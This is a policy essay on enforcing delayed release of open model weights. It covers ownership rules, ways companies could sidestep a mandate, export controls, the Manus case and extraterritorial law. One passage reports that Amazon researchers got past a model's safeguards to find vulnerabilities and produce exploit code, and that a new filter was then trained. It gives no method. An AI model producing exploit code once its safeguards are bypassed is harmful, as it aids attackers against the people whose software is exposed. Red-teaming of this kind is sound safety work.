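China's commerce ministry adopted its own 50% rule ten days after the American one, in Notification 61 of October 9, 2025. Under the rule, officials refuse an export licence by default when the buyer or end user is on China's control list or watch list, or is at least 50% owned by a company on either list. White & Case reads the rule as limited to the items in that notification, mainly rare earths and certain semiconductor and AI items, but says it's unclear whether the rule applies to China's other export controls.

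Neither 50% rule is operating now. The US suspended its rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. China paused its October 2025 controls after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. That pause now ends on the same day, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The suspended US rule is separate from the Treasury's older 50% rule for financial sanctions, on which the Commerce Department modelled it.

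A newer American rule is based on headquarters instead of shareholdings. Since November 19, 2026, data centres using advanced American chips have needed a licence to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also applies if only the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting the chips through a subsidiary in a third country. A mandate written this way would cover the Larkspur subsidiary however many companies stood between it and the parent, but would stop applying if the parent moved its headquarters abroad.

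### Obeying the letter of the mandate

A developer could rearrange other facts besides ownership. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways companies might minimise their duties under the EU's AI Act. It uses the term "avoision" for conduct between avoidance and evasion. Such conduct complies with the letter of a law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the company.

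The taxonomy has three tiers. A company can try to stay outside the law's scope. If it can't, it can look for an exemption, and failing that, it can arrange to fall into a category with lighter duties. The taxonomy's example of avoiding scope is seed producers who responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals, which the rules didn't count as genetic modification.

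Most of the corporate arrangements in the table are attempts to escape the mandate's scope. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to try something similar under the AI Act by distancing their systems from the EU market. But Larkspur could also stay at home and exploit the mandate's exemptions. If the mandate let developers share weights for research during the six months, Larkspur might sign up thousands of "research partners" with little interest in research. Yew and colleagues cite the precedent of Japan, which used a scientific exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

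Larkspur could get its model into a lighter regulatory category by publishing a version that scored just below the mandate's capability threshold, then releasing a small add-on file that restored the missing capability. Yew and colleagues describe a similar move by Chrysler, which imported its 2001 mini-cruiser as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under more lenient environmental rules. A foreign affiliate would make the add-on harder to police, because Larkspur could publish the weaker model at home and have the affiliate release the add-on.

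Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documented avoision of the AI Act so far, so the taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for drafters than as a forecast of what companies will do. Whether a company uses a manoeuvre depends largely on whether the manoeuvre is less burdensome than compliance. The mandate burdens Larkspur mainly by delaying publication. Using an existing subsidiary is a very small burden by comparison, so the law should deal with that route explicitly.

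A legislature can't list every manoeuvre in advance, so it would probably add a general anti-circumvention clause. The clause might count an arrangement as publication by the developer if the arrangement's main purpose is to publish a covered model early. Investigators could look for evidence of that purpose, such as emails or a transfer of weights to a dormant subsidiary two days before release. But companies also train models abroad because electricity is cheap or their researchers live there, and the main purpose is hard to prove when a company has several.

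A clause based on effect would cover any arrangement that leads to early publication. This would avoid arguments about motive, but it would also catch accidents and deals made in good faith. I expect a workable law to use specific duties for subsidiaries and licences, with a purpose clause as a fallback for arrangements nobody foresaw.

### Moves and countermoves

Companies and other governments can also respond to each new provision. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats regulation as a game in which governments compete with one another and companies act strategically, sometimes by trying to capture the rules. A company facing a costly rule can comply, relocate or exit, and governments respond in turn. This creates a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmented regulation, which subjects companies to several sets of rules at once.

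In Larkspur's case, the home government first passes the mandate. Larkspur can then comply by waiting six months or relocate the release to its subsidiary. It can also exit, either by giving up open weights and selling only API access, or by leaving the home market. If it uses the subsidiary, the home government can extend the law to affiliates. The subsidiary's host country might then promise never to adopt a mandate, to attract more labs, or it might adopt one of its own.

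Closing the affiliate gap can therefore increase fragmentation. The home law might require six months of public API access before publication, and the host country might require a security review before anyone outside the company can use the model. The subsidiary would have to satisfy both, and the host's review would delay the start of the six months. Lancieri and colleagues expect these pressures to encourage harmonisation among clubs of countries with similar interests, but they also expect conflicting interests to hinder it and push countries towards isolationism.

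The two 50% rules show how quickly governments can respond. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor who sits on advisory bodies to the commerce ministry, argues in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* that China's rule was a reciprocal response to the American one. By Cui's count, the American rule raised the number of Chinese entities under restriction from just over 1,100 to many thousands. Cui isn't a neutral observer, but the two rules did appear within two weeks of each other, and both were on hold by the end of November. A duty on domestic parent companies would be less provocative, because it wouldn't restrict foreign companies' trade.

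### Would developers leave?

Critics of national restrictions usually warn that developers will go elsewhere. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and 77 within days.

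Many of the signatories had money at stake. ComplexDiscovery points out that Nvidia sells the hardware people use to run downloaded models, that Meta and Mistral publish weights, and that the venture firms fund start-ups that can't afford the best closed models. This doesn't make the letter wrong, and OpenAI and Google, whose strongest models are closed, also signed it. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

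"Drive innovation overseas" could mean that existing companies move, that founders start new ones abroad, or that foreign competitors win customers from companies that stay. Foreign competitors are already winning customers without any American developer leaving.

Two days earlier, the accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies had made a more specific argument about a different policy, in a letter opposing cutting Americans off from Chinese open models. An Atlantic Council essay by JP Schnapper-Casteras quotes the signatories' warning that a ban would work as "a tax on intelligence", raising American start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept their access. In a survey the letter cited, nearly half the founders used open-weight models in their products. That is decent evidence that a ban would hurt companies that stayed. A staging mandate would be much milder, because it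 would delay new domestic models and leave existing ones available.

American AI developers have had no staging rule to escape, but other companies have moved work or their legal home abroad when restrictions were burdensome enough. In the 1990s, some encryption firms developed products abroad to get round American export controls. According to the law firm O'Melveny, Chinese technology companies have changed their legal home to cope with conflicting Chinese and American restrictions.

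A six-month wait probably isn't enough reason for an established lab to move abroad. Larkspur would have to persuade its researchers to emigrate, and competitors at home would gladly hire those who refused. Its investors would have to accept a move to another legal jurisdiction and the risk that either government might later block a sale. Among its customers, domestic government agencies might object to the move even if foreign buyers didn't.

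Getting chips could be a bigger obstacle. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, but Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. If Larkspur were American, its subsidiary in Singapore could qualify, but the exclusion would no longer apply once Larkspur moved its headquarters there. Keeping an American parent makes chips easier to get, but it also preserves the link to the United States that a well-drafted mandate would use to cover the subsidiary.

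The letter's warning is more convincing for companies that don't exist yet. A founder choosing between two cities has no staff or data centre to move, and may worry less about the six-month delay than about what the legislature does next. A start-up that earns its money from model downloads would also lose more from the delay than a company with a large API business. Any loss of start-ups to other countries would be gradual, and hard to measure because nobody counts the companies that founders decided to start elsewhere.

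### Manus

China provides the most complete recent example of a government pursuing an AI company that moved abroad. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched an AI agent called Manus in March 2025. That summer it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By the end of the year it reported annual recurring revenue of $100 million, growing 20% a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Meta completed its purchase of the company in late December for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

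China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's acquisition of Manus on January 8, 2026. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that in March China barred two Manus co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under security review rules that took effect in 2021.

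The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. O'Melveny notes that it referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, and concludes that moving a company's corporate seat won't exempt it from Chinese scrutiny if its founders, core technology or research infrastructure come from or remain connected to China. This standard is much broader than a 50% test and much less predictable for companies.

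Meta complied, and by early June it had cut off Manus's access to its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Later that month, Manus's early investors were planning to buy it back for $2 billion, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that Manus was independent again under its founding team by September. On October 8, its parent announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

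The Manus case is relevant to Larkspur because it shows how much a determined government can do after a company has changed its legal home. The circumstances differ, since Manus did not move to avoid a staged-release rule, and Beijing was blocking a sale to an American company, not the publication of a model. Much of Beijing's leverage probably came from having the co-founders in China. A government would have less leverage if it had to go to court before restricting an executive's travel, or if the company's executives had already left. Founders who have watched the case may also leave earlier, before they have built anything at home for the government to claim.

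The unwinding took months, which was tolerable because the parties could return the money, separate the computer systems and delete data. If Larkspur's new owner had published its weights in December, an order in April could not have recovered them. A legislature could require developers to notify the government before they sell the company, move its headquarters or transfer control of a covered model abroad, and forbid them to proceed until officials had reviewed the plan.

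## Can export controls keep unreleased weights in the country?

A government could use export controls, which many countries already have, to check transfers of weights before they happen. These controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. If Larkspur needed a licence to give its foreign affiliate the weights of a covered model, officials could refuse it, or grant it on condition that the affiliate published nothing until the six months were over. Export controls suit weights that only the developer holds, but they are nearly useless for weights that are already public. American law makes this problem worse, because publishing a file usually takes it outside the export rules.

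### What counts as an export

The US Export Administration Regulations cover most products that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to physical goods such as chips, to software, and to "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

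Larkspur would be exporting its weights if it sent them to a server in Singapore, or if an engineer flew there with them on a hard drive. Even after that export, the regulations can require a licence for a reexport, in which the recipient sends the weights on to another country, and for a transfer between two parties inside the same foreign country.

Unlike the 50% rules, an export control does not depend on who owns the recipient. A company incorporated abroad is a foreign person, so Larkspur would need the same licence for a wholly owned subsidiary, an independent licensee or a sister company under a foreign holding company. The control therefore covers the licensing deal that an ownership test misses. But it only covers weights that leave the country. If the affiliate trains its own model abroad, it needs only code and expertise from Larkspur, and the government would have to control those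 too.

An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the rule on deemed exports, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an American Larkspur gave a Canadian engineer at its head office a copy of controlled weights, that would count as an export to Canada. Lawful permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

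Much of the answer depends on what counts as a "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who can copy the weights has probably received the technology, but someone who only uses a chatbot has not seen the weights.

### How publication ends the control

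The published exclusion puts most public information outside the export regulations. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, unclassified technology or software stops being subject to the regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough, according to *Publicly Available*, a guide from SLAC, an American national laboratory.

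The exclusion suits scientific papers, since controlling papers that are already in every university library would achieve little and would restrict free discussion. It works oddly for model weights, because Larkspur might need a licence to send its weights to one affiliate under a strict contract but not to give them to everyone in the world.

The condition about dissemination is partly open to interpretation. If Larkspur's terms forbade users from passing on copies, the weights would probably remain subject to the regulations. Restrictions on use, such as the revenue clause in Kimi K3's licence, are harder to classify because they limit what a company does with the files more than who may have them.

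Suppose Larkspur sends the weights to its affiliate without a licence, and the affiliate posts them the next morning. The transfer was illegal, and the government can fine Larkspur for it. But under the plain wording of the exclusion, the weights are now published, so nobody needs a licence to download them or pass them on.

The export rule therefore has to apply before publication, and it isn't enough by itself, because Larkspur could skip the affiliate and post the weights on a public hub from its own head office. The government might argue that the files reached a foreign server before the page went live, but the whole policy would then depend on a technicality. It would be safer to use both rules. The staging mandate would forbid Larkspur from publishing early, and the export control would stop it from privately passing the weights to someone abroad whom the mandate does not bind.

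A government could also amend the exclusion so that it did not apply to a covered model during the waiting period. The American text already allows exceptions in two later paragraphs, so another would fit. But the developer would then need official permission to publish, which raises a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime.

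### The diffusion rule

The United States has come close to licensing the export of weights once. On January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also created a classification number, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, puts the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, about ten times its figure for GPT-4. A company would have needed a licence to export weights above that threshold, reexport them or transfer them within a foreign country. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the control did not apply to weights freely available to the public.

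The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, were in the first. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the third, where officials would normally refuse a licence. Nearly all other countries were in the second. Companies based in the United States or a first-tier country could apply for a general authorisation to send weights to first-tier countries without separate licences. They had to meet 19 requirements, including limits on how fast anyone could draw data out of the systems that held the weights.

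An American Larkspur could have used that authorisation to get round a staging mandate by sending its weights to a subsidiary in London without a separate licence. The subsidiary could probably then have published them, since the control on weights exempted published models. BIS was trying to keep weights away from China, and London was safe for that purpose. But a friendly country with fast internet and no matching rule is a likely place to release a model early, so an export control meant to support a staging mandate would have to cover allies too.

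The rule even gave some developers a reason to publish. It covered weights that a foreign developer had trained on American-controlled chips, unless the developer made them public. CSIS describes open-sourcing as a possible way out for countries in the second tier, whose developers could avoid American licensing by publishing their models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects more broadly that the exemption left most open-source development outside the controls. An export control that ends when the developer publishes may have merits as a policy towards China, but it rewards publication, which a staging mandate is supposed to delay.

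Companies never had to comply with the control on weights. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says most of the rule would apply to them 120 days after publication, and Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives that date as May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. It planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement later. More than a year afterwards, Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) still described the licensing requirement for weights as one that BIS was not enforcing, so the requirement may still be on the books.

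### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Thirteen months after abandoning the diffusion rule, the same administration imposed a much broader control on a single company. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of Amazon's report, and Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

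The June directive was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. BIS can impose the requirement at once, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The June letter covered every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that this included people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

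The order's breadth turned an export control into a worldwide shutdown. If it had covered only users abroad, Anthropic could have tried to block foreign internet addresses and kept serving users in the United States. But it also covered foreign nationals inside the country, and Anthropic could not tell whether a user in Ohio was, for example, a Canadian student.

The letter had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation may have been a reasonable basis for keeping the models from those countries, but it was a strange basis for a ban that applied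 equally to Canadians.

The order also assumed that using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes the bill as a sign that the existing rules did not traditionally cover such use.

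The department could have replied that access can transfer some of a model's capability, because a competitor can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein raises another possibility, that some outputs, such as those that help someone carry out a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. This is more plausible, but the letter named the two models and no particular outputs.

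Most of these objections would disappear if the government controlled only the transfer of weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. An order limited to weights would not have required Anthropic to turn away any API customers, since those customers never receive the weights. It would still have affected foreign employees who work with the weights.

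The department would have to explain why the weights are controlled technology. The regulations define technology by the items it helps someone develop, produce or use, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter did not identify any such items. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria and put the models that meet them in a holding category of the control list. For a staging mandate, this would be much better than another private letter, because Larkspur would know before it finished training whether it needed a licence.

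The Commerce Department lifted the order in steps. On June 26 it let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and extended access to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. By then an American customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that on June 30 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the controls on both models "are withdrawn". Anthropic restored access the next day.

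Officials in effect used export licensing to run a staged release of Mythos 5, approving a list of users before they dropped the controls. They also got concessions from Anthropic, which trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

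The direct security benefit is harder to see. Anthropic tested other models on the examples from Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from capabilities they could also get from Moonshot, a Chinese company that the order did not bind.

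### Why the order would not have worked on published weights

The order took Fable 5, one of the world's most capable models, offline within hours because Anthropic controlled access to it. That does not contradict the common claim that Washington has no tool for published weights. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the files would probably have been outside the regulations by the time the letter arrived three days later, and Anthropic could not have switched off the copies. Reddie says open-weight models have so far avoided export licensing because published weights are practically impossible to contain.

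The US government can apply export controls to weights that an American company has not yet published, but it needs to know about them in time. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) interviewed Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, who could not see how the government could permit an open-weight Mythos if it took its own reasoning in June at face value. McGuire guessed that open models would reach that level in about eight months. He added that such controls only work on companies under American jurisdiction, which excludes Chinese developers.

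The administration has since moved in the other direction, reportedly exempting open-weight models from its testing framework. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests the administration may want more American open-weight models.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. For a staging mandate, the most useful chokepoint is probably the developer's storage, because only the developer and its contractors can reach the complete files before release. Another is computing power, since a foreign affiliate that trains its own model has no weights to import but may need American chips. The November rule shows that the government is willing to regulate remote access to them.

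Graylin and Rosenwasser are more pessimistic about controls of any kind. They argue that three years of restrictions on chips failed to open a lasting gap with China and may have helped to close it, by forcing Chinese companies to build a cheaper system of their own and give it away. It is hard to know how far those companies would have got with unlimited access to American chips. Their argument is also about denying foreigners a technology indefinitely, so it has much less force against a licence requirement that ends after six months and leaves API access open throughout.

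### China's Announcement No. 48

China has proposed a system in which an official decision would come before publication. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The Ministry of Commerce published the proposal as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and an annex sets out their scope. The others are in biomedicine and solar power.

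The announced additions to the catalogue were a draft, and the public had until November 15 to comment. But the ministries also created a temporary rule that applies from the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry, even if they had already begun the export, and give details of the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price.

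A company must register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad. It must also register when a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or actual controller. The ministry can add other situations by notice.

The provision on changes of control would cover one of the corporate manoeuvres open to Larkspur. If a Chinese Larkspur placed itself under a foreign holding company, it would have to register even if no files crossed the border, because a foreign party might now control its technology. A future deal like Meta's purchase of Manus could also require registration if the technology were on the list and its controller were still Chinese. The commerce ministry could then review the deal before it closed rather than after.

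Registration gives the ministry notice, but the announcement sets out no criteria for refusing an export. Registration may also miss some transfers. If Larkspur copied the weights to its own servers in another country without selling or licensing them, none of the named situations would clearly apply. The draft catalogue would go further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. In that respect it is much narrower than the American order of June, and it suits staged release better because it would not restrict the API stage.

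The draft doesn't cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so DeepSeek wouldn't need a licence for the weights it published in 2025. The draft seems to treat a first release differently. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, which implies that the developer of a restricted model would need some form of approval before publishing it. The American rules don't require such approval.

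Beijing probably doesn't intend the step to delay many releases, since the commerce ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But a government could use the same licensing system to enforce staged release by adding a waiting period. It could issue the licence automatically after six months of public API access, so officials would never have to decide whether a model was safe.

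Some Chinese scholars favour the stricter tiers that Cheung and Wang described. A catalogue of restricted models could mark the boundary between those tiers, although the October draft, as AsiaOne describes it, proposes an easier procedure for open-source exports and no outright ban. A tier whose models had to stay closed would be much harsher than a staging mandate, because Larkspur would have no release date to wait for. Larkspur would then be far more tempted to use a foreign affiliate that could publish immediately.

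### A licence for Larkspur's affiliate

If Larkspur were based in the country whose rules apply, and its model were powerful enough to be covered, its position would depend on whether it sent the unpublished weights to an affiliate or posted them publicly itself.

| Regime | Status | Sending weights privately to a foreign affiliate | Posting weights publicly from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule | Never enforced against exporters of weights | Licence needed, except for approved companies sending to first-tier countries | No licence |
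| An order like the one of June 2026 | Withdrawn on June 30, 2026 | Licence needed for any country | Unclear, because the published exclusion might apply |
| China's interim registration | Began on October 16, 2026 | Registration needed if the affiliate receives ownership or a licence | Unclear, because there is no single recipient to register |
| China's draft catalogue | Proposed in October 2026 | Licence probably needed | Simplified licence |

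None of these regimes was designed to support a waiting period, so a government that copied one would have to change it. A complete ban on transfers would be a mistake, because Larkspur may need copies of the weights in foreign data centres to serve its API customers there. The mandate requires a period of API access, so the export control shouldn't make that access slower or more expensive. A conditional licence would be better, because it could let the affiliate run the model on secured servers while forbidding it to publish the weights or pass them on until the waiting period ended.

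The licence should also avoid locking out Larkspur's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American labs at up to 70%. A deemed-export rule would affect fewer people than that, since many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, but a lab that had to lock out even a fifth of its engineers would be in serious trouble. McGuire recalls that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export rules because of the effect on business. A staging mandate could exempt employees in the same way without becoming much weaker, because giving an engineer access to the weights at work doesn't publish them. An engineer who took a copy home to another country would still be exporting it.

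Officials would be unlikely to catch a transfer as it happened. A model the size of GLM-5.2 fits on one hard drive and takes about 20 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection. Enforcement would depend mostly on the company's access records, employees willing to report a breach, and penalties large enough to deter managers. These measures are weak against a determined thief, but they would probably work better against Larkspur, a company with offices, customers and a compliance department.

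There may also be a little time to undo an unlicensed transfer, because the affiliate can still delete its copies if it hasn't published them or passed them on. The law could require Larkspur to report a breach within hours, and could reduce the penalty if the affiliate deletes the files before anyone else gets them.

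## Can a country's law bind a release made abroad?

Export controls do not cover a foreign lab's own model, or anything Larkspur trains after it moves. To delay those releases, a government has to apply its law to actions in another country. International law permits this fairly often, but making the foreign company obey is much harder.

### Territory, nationality and effects

A state has the strongest claim to regulate conduct that happens on its territory, and it is often enough for part of the conduct to happen there. In 1926 a French steamer, the Lotus, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey could prosecute him because the deaths had happened aboard a Turkish ship, which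 the court treated like Turkish territory. Later treaties changed the rule for ship collisions, but the reasoning still applies elsewhere. A government could argue that a release happens partly on its territory if people there download weights that a developer uploaded abroad.

A state can also regulate its own nationals wherever they are. Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in Paris, ignored subpoenas to testify at a criminal trial in Washington in the 1920s. In 1932 the US Supreme Court upheld fines of $60,000, which the government could collect from his property in the United States. Nationality would therefore justify a mandate that covered Larkspur wherever its engineer uploaded the files, but not one that covered a foreign lab.

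A government that wanted to cover a foreign lab would probably rely on the domestic effects of the lab's conduct. The leading American case, from 1945, involved the aluminium producer Alcoa, which had moved its foreign business into a separate Canadian company owned by the same shareholders. The Canadian company joined a cartel with European producers. An American appeals court held that the company had broken American law, because the cartel's members had meant to restrict imports into the United States and could not show that they had failed. Larkspur's shareholders might try much the same reorganisation as Alcoa's.

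Jurisdiction based on effects is too broad for open weights. A model on a public hub can have effects in every country with an internet connection, so every government could claim authority over the same release. American competition law now requires effects that are direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable. A lab can foresee that people abroad will download its model, but the harm is arguably indirect because someone else has to decide to use the model for a crime.

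### The power to enforce

The Lotus judgment gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that no state may exercise its power inside another without permission. Turkey could arrest the officer because the ship came to Constantinople. The American government could collect from Blackmer because he had left property in the United States.

A government can ask other countries for help enforcing its law, but their courts often won't collect a foreign fine, even though they regularly enforce foreign judgments in private disputes over contracts and debts. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1825 that no country's courts execute the penal laws of another, and American courts still broadly follow that rule. Extradition usually requires that both countries treat the conduct as a crime, and a country without a staging mandate is unlikely to treat early publication as one.

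### Yahoo and Google

In 2000 two French campaign groups sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. Displaying such objects is an offence in France. Yahoo replied that its servers were in the United States, where the listings were legal, and that it couldn't tell which visitors were French. The Paris court noted that Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French. Experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of them from their internet addresses, and about 90% if it also asked visitors to declare their nationality. In November the court gave Yahoo three months to block French users, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day it was late.

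Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions in January 2001 but said the French order was not the reason. It also asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable. A judge in California did so on free-speech grounds, but an appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 without settling the question. The French groups never tried to collect the penalty. France had declared its law applicable and may have changed Yahoo's behaviour, but nobody established that the penalty could be enforced in California.

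A later French dispute, with Google, was about how far a removal order should reach. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links about them from the results for their name. Google removed such links from its European sites but not from google.com, and later offered to hide them from searchers who appeared to be in the requester's country. The French data protection authority, CNIL, demanded removal worldwide and, in 2016, fined Google €100,000.

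The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law required Google to remove the links only from the versions of its search engine for member states. Google also had to prevent EU users from reaching the links through other versions, or at least seriously discourage them. The court added that EU law did not prohibit worldwide removal orders, so the ruling gives little support to the view that such orders are always unlawful. France's highest administrative court then annulled the fine.

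In both cases, geoblocking was a tolerable compromise because the material stayed on the company's servers, so the company could decide at each visit whether to show it. The same compromise could work for API access but not for weights, because the 10% of visitors a block misses can download the files and share them with everyone else. To preserve the six-month delay, a court would have to forbid publication everywhere, and EU law did not require that kind of order against Google.

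### The American presumption

American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States. Under the Supreme Court's test, a court first looks for a clear indication that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct or interest Congress was concerned with, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

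In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia sued in New York over misleading figures from the bank's Florida subsidiary. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the securities statute was concerned with purchases and sales in the United States. It also held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not extend a statute abroad. That is a problem for S.5061, which relies on the words "interstate or foreign commerce". In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), a trademark case, the court held that confusion among American consumers was not enough for US trademark law to apply if the infringing conduct happened abroad.

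Suppose Congress passed a six-month mandate without mentioning foreign conduct, and Larkspur's engineer uploaded the weights from a hotel in Toronto. Larkspur would argue that the mandate regulates the upload, which took place in Canada. The government would argue that it regulates the decision to publish, which executives made at head office in the United States. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that the mandate covers American companies wherever they or their agents publish. It could also expressly cover foreign labs whose models Americans download. The presumption against extraterritoriality is only a rule for interpreting statutes, so clear wording overcomes it.

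### When a foreign model enters the EU market

The EU's AI Act is the best working example of a law that covers foreign model developers. It does not require staged release, but a legislature could copy its rules for which foreign companies are covered.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers providers that place models on the EU market, even if they are outside the EU. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The place of training does not matter. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that even the duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the model was trained, as long as it reaches the EU market.

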